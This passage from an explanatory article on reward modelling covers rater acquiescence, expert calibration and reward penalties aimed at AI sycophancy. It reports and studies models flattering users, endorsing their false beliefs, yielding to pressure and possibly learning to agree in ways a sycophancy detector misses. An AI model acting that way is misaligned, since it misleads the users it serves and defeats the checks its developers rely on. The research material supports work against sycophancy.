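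Automatic yeses and leniency both lower ρ when the question is whether an answer is good, so the model can't separate them from one wording of the question. The word "severity" can also be misleading. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that every AI model it tested on hate speech had a lower severity than the median human rater, which here meant it flagged content more readily. An AI model might do this because it is strict about hate speech or because it leans towards yes.

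A severity model corrects for differences between raters, so it can't remove a bias they all share. If nearly all raters favor flattering answers, their approval raises those answers' estimated quality, θ.

### Finding habitual yea-sayers

Mixture models assume that the data come from different groups or processes, and estimate how common each one is. Suppose 10% of raters say yes to everything and the rest answer on content. A rater judges six answers, three with "Is this good?" and three with "Is this bad?", and says yes every time. If someone answering on content would say yes half the time, six yeses in a row have a probability of 1 in 64. The chance that this rater is a yea-sayer is then:

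0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/64) = 88%

If all six questions had asked whether the answer was good, and 90% of the answers deserved a yes, the chance would be only 17%. More generally, Plieninger and Heck note that any model of acquiescence needs both regular and reversed questions to separate acquiescence from what people really think.

*A Constrained Factor Mixture Analysis Model* applied this approach to attitude questionnaires completed by children and adolescents in Germany, Australia and the United States. It put between 7% and 20% of respondents in groups that answered inconsistently when the wording was reversed. These respondents may not all be yea-sayers, since a young reader who misses a "not" can give the same inconsistent answers.

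Plieninger and Heck's model allows for each person sometimes saying yes automatically. They tested it on simulated data from 250 people answering 20 questions, half of them reversed. When the data contained acquiescence, a standard statistical criterion correctly selected their model over one without acquiescence 82% of the time. In another simulation, the model overestimated acquiescence because it was rare. A paid rater could easily answer 20 such questions, but most chatbot users give far too few ratings for this method.

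Developers can't easily apply these methods to old data. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used collections of human feedback lack repeated or reworded items. They also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters or giving them less weight would produce a better reward model.

### Comparing raters with experts

A small set of expert labels can reveal problems that reversed wording misses. Let a be the share of sound answers that ordinary raters approve, b the share of unsound answers they approve, and g the share of answers in a new batch that are sound. The observed approval rate is P = ag + b(1 − g), which gives:

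g = (P − b) / (a − b)

Suppose experts identify 100 sound and 100 unsound answers, and ordinary raters approve 90% of the sound ones (a) and 50% of the unsound ones (b). If the raters approve 74% of a new batch, the estimated share of sound answers in it (g) is (0.74 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5), or 60%. The margin of error is about 13 points even if the new batch is very large, because 200 expert labels give only rough estimates of a and b. The margin grows as a and b get closer.

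Unsound answers that raters approved count towards b whether the cause was habit, leniency or a shared mistake. Expert labels can also catch a misunderstanding that consistency checks miss. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each rater may be perfectly consistent but still measure something the developer didn't intend.

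Hofstetter, Miller and colleagues (2020) report in *A De-biased Direct Question Approach to Measuring Consumers' Willingness to Pay* that correcting price surveys afterwards gives results close to real payments in some applications but not in others. Their own method for consumer products worked well in two studies, but it assumes that how much people overstate their willingness to pay depends on the type of product, so a correction for one type may not suit another.

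The same problem could ruin a correction for flattery. Suppose raters approve 80% of unsound answers that flatter the user, instead of the usual 50%. If 20% of a batch of flattering answers are sound, raters will approve 82% of the batch. A developer who uses the usual 50% for b will conclude that 80% of the batch is sound. The experts therefore need to label enough flattering answers to estimate b separately for them.

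These estimates can also improve individual labels. In the ordinary batch, 73% of the approved answers are sound, so the developer could count a thumbs-up as 0.73 in training. In the flattering batch, only 22% of the approved answers are sound, so a thumbs-up would count as 0.22.

AI graders can be calibrated in a similar way, and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites earlier work suggesting that this often removes a model's bias towards yes or no. But calibration can't help a grader that fails to notice faults, because its verdicts on good and bad answers barely differ.

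### A penalty for agreement

Instead of correcting the labels, developers can correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty when an answer endorses a user's false belief:

corrected reward = r − λA

As before, A is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. When the user has no false belief, there is no penalty. The researchers looked for the smallest change to the trained model that stops training from making it agree more, and proved that the right penalty is:

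λ = max(0, (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ and m₀ are again the average values of e^(βr) for agreeing and correcting answers from the starting model. In the café example with β = 10, m₁/m₀ is about 2.8, so λ is 0.104, which exactly cancels the flattering answer's lead in reward. With this penalty, the model still flatters 20% of the time after training, the same as before, instead of 41% without the penalty. A larger penalty would be needed to make it less sycophantic than it was at the start.

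The right penalty also depends on how strongly the developer trains the model. In the earlier example where a few corrections earned very high rewards, λ is 0.33 at β = 1 but zero at β = 2, because stronger training already favours those corrections. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This penalty stops agreement from rising on average, but it could still rise on some prompts.

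Measuring A is the hardest part. A detector has to recognise that the user is wrong and that the answer endorses the mistake. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can support the belief by leaving out facts that contradict it. During training, the model may also learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but they point to an earlier experiment in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024). Papadatos and Freedman trained a small classifier to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity and subtracted its score from the reward. They then had a chatbot write up to 32 pieces of feedback on each of 300 poems and selected the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more candidates made the feedback depend more on whether the user liked the poem under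 the original reward, but less under the corrected one.

That experiment only selected among finished answers, so the chatbot could not learn to evade the classifier. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested a different penalty during training. They used comparisons that made models sycophantic through their overall pattern, not through any single example. Methods that changed only the data or the standard training objective failed to prevent the sycophancy.

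Fel and colleagues instead penalised a model when its preference for one answer over another depended on an internal signal of sycophancy. The model could still represent whether an answer agreed with the user, but that agreement had less influence on its preference. This reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and preserved their general abilities. The result is encouraging evidence that developers can correct for biased feedback during training, but the study didn't test Shapira and colleagues' formula or yes/no labels.

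### Users who are right

If the detector can't tell whether a user is right, the penalty may discourage all agreement. Suppose a user is right, the starting model agrees 80% of the time, and the reward is otherwise the same for agreeing and disagreeing. With β = 10, a penalty of 0.104 reduces agreement to 59%.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar problem when they trained four small models to resist pressure. They measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one without evidence, and how often it corrected a wrong answer when given good evidence. The training made three of the models yield less to pressure on all four sets of questions. But on three of the sets, each of these models became worse at using evidence, at least when the evidence came in one of two forms. The fourth model,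 which had rarely yielded before training, yielded more afterwards.

The damage was sometimes severe. On fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B yielded to pressure 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected mistakes about 50 points less often. The same model improved on both measures when asked about little-known people and works, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Training for both goals together reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

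Even before this training, the share of mistakes the models corrected was 7 to 15 points lower when the user presented the evidence as a personal opinion instead of a reference note. The models therefore yielded too readily to unsupported pressure but also discounted good evidence from users.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers a possible reason why sycophancy is hard to separate from updating on information in context. Models that more readily adopted a user's answer also more readily adopted an answer from another source, and the two rates moved together under simple measures against sycophancy. A model that agrees less after such a measure may just have become less likely to adopt an answer from any source.

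Training models to reason about their uncertainty may reduce sycophancy more selectively than simply training them to be sceptical of users, which could make them reject true information. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested 1,000 cases in which a model was wrong and the user hesitantly suggested the right answer. Models trained to reason about their uncertainty accepted 65% to 80% of these corrections and also resisted wrong suggestions well.

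Signal detection theory can show whether a model's judgment has improved or only its readiness to agree has changed. Suppose a model agrees with 90% of users who are right and 50% of users who are wrong, and a penalty lowers these figures to 74% and 26%. Its d′, which measures how well it tells the two groups apart, is about 1.3 in both cases, so its judgment hasn't improved. A developer who tested it only on mistaken users would see agreement fall by almost half, and wouldn't notice that the model now disagrees with about a quarter of the users who are right.
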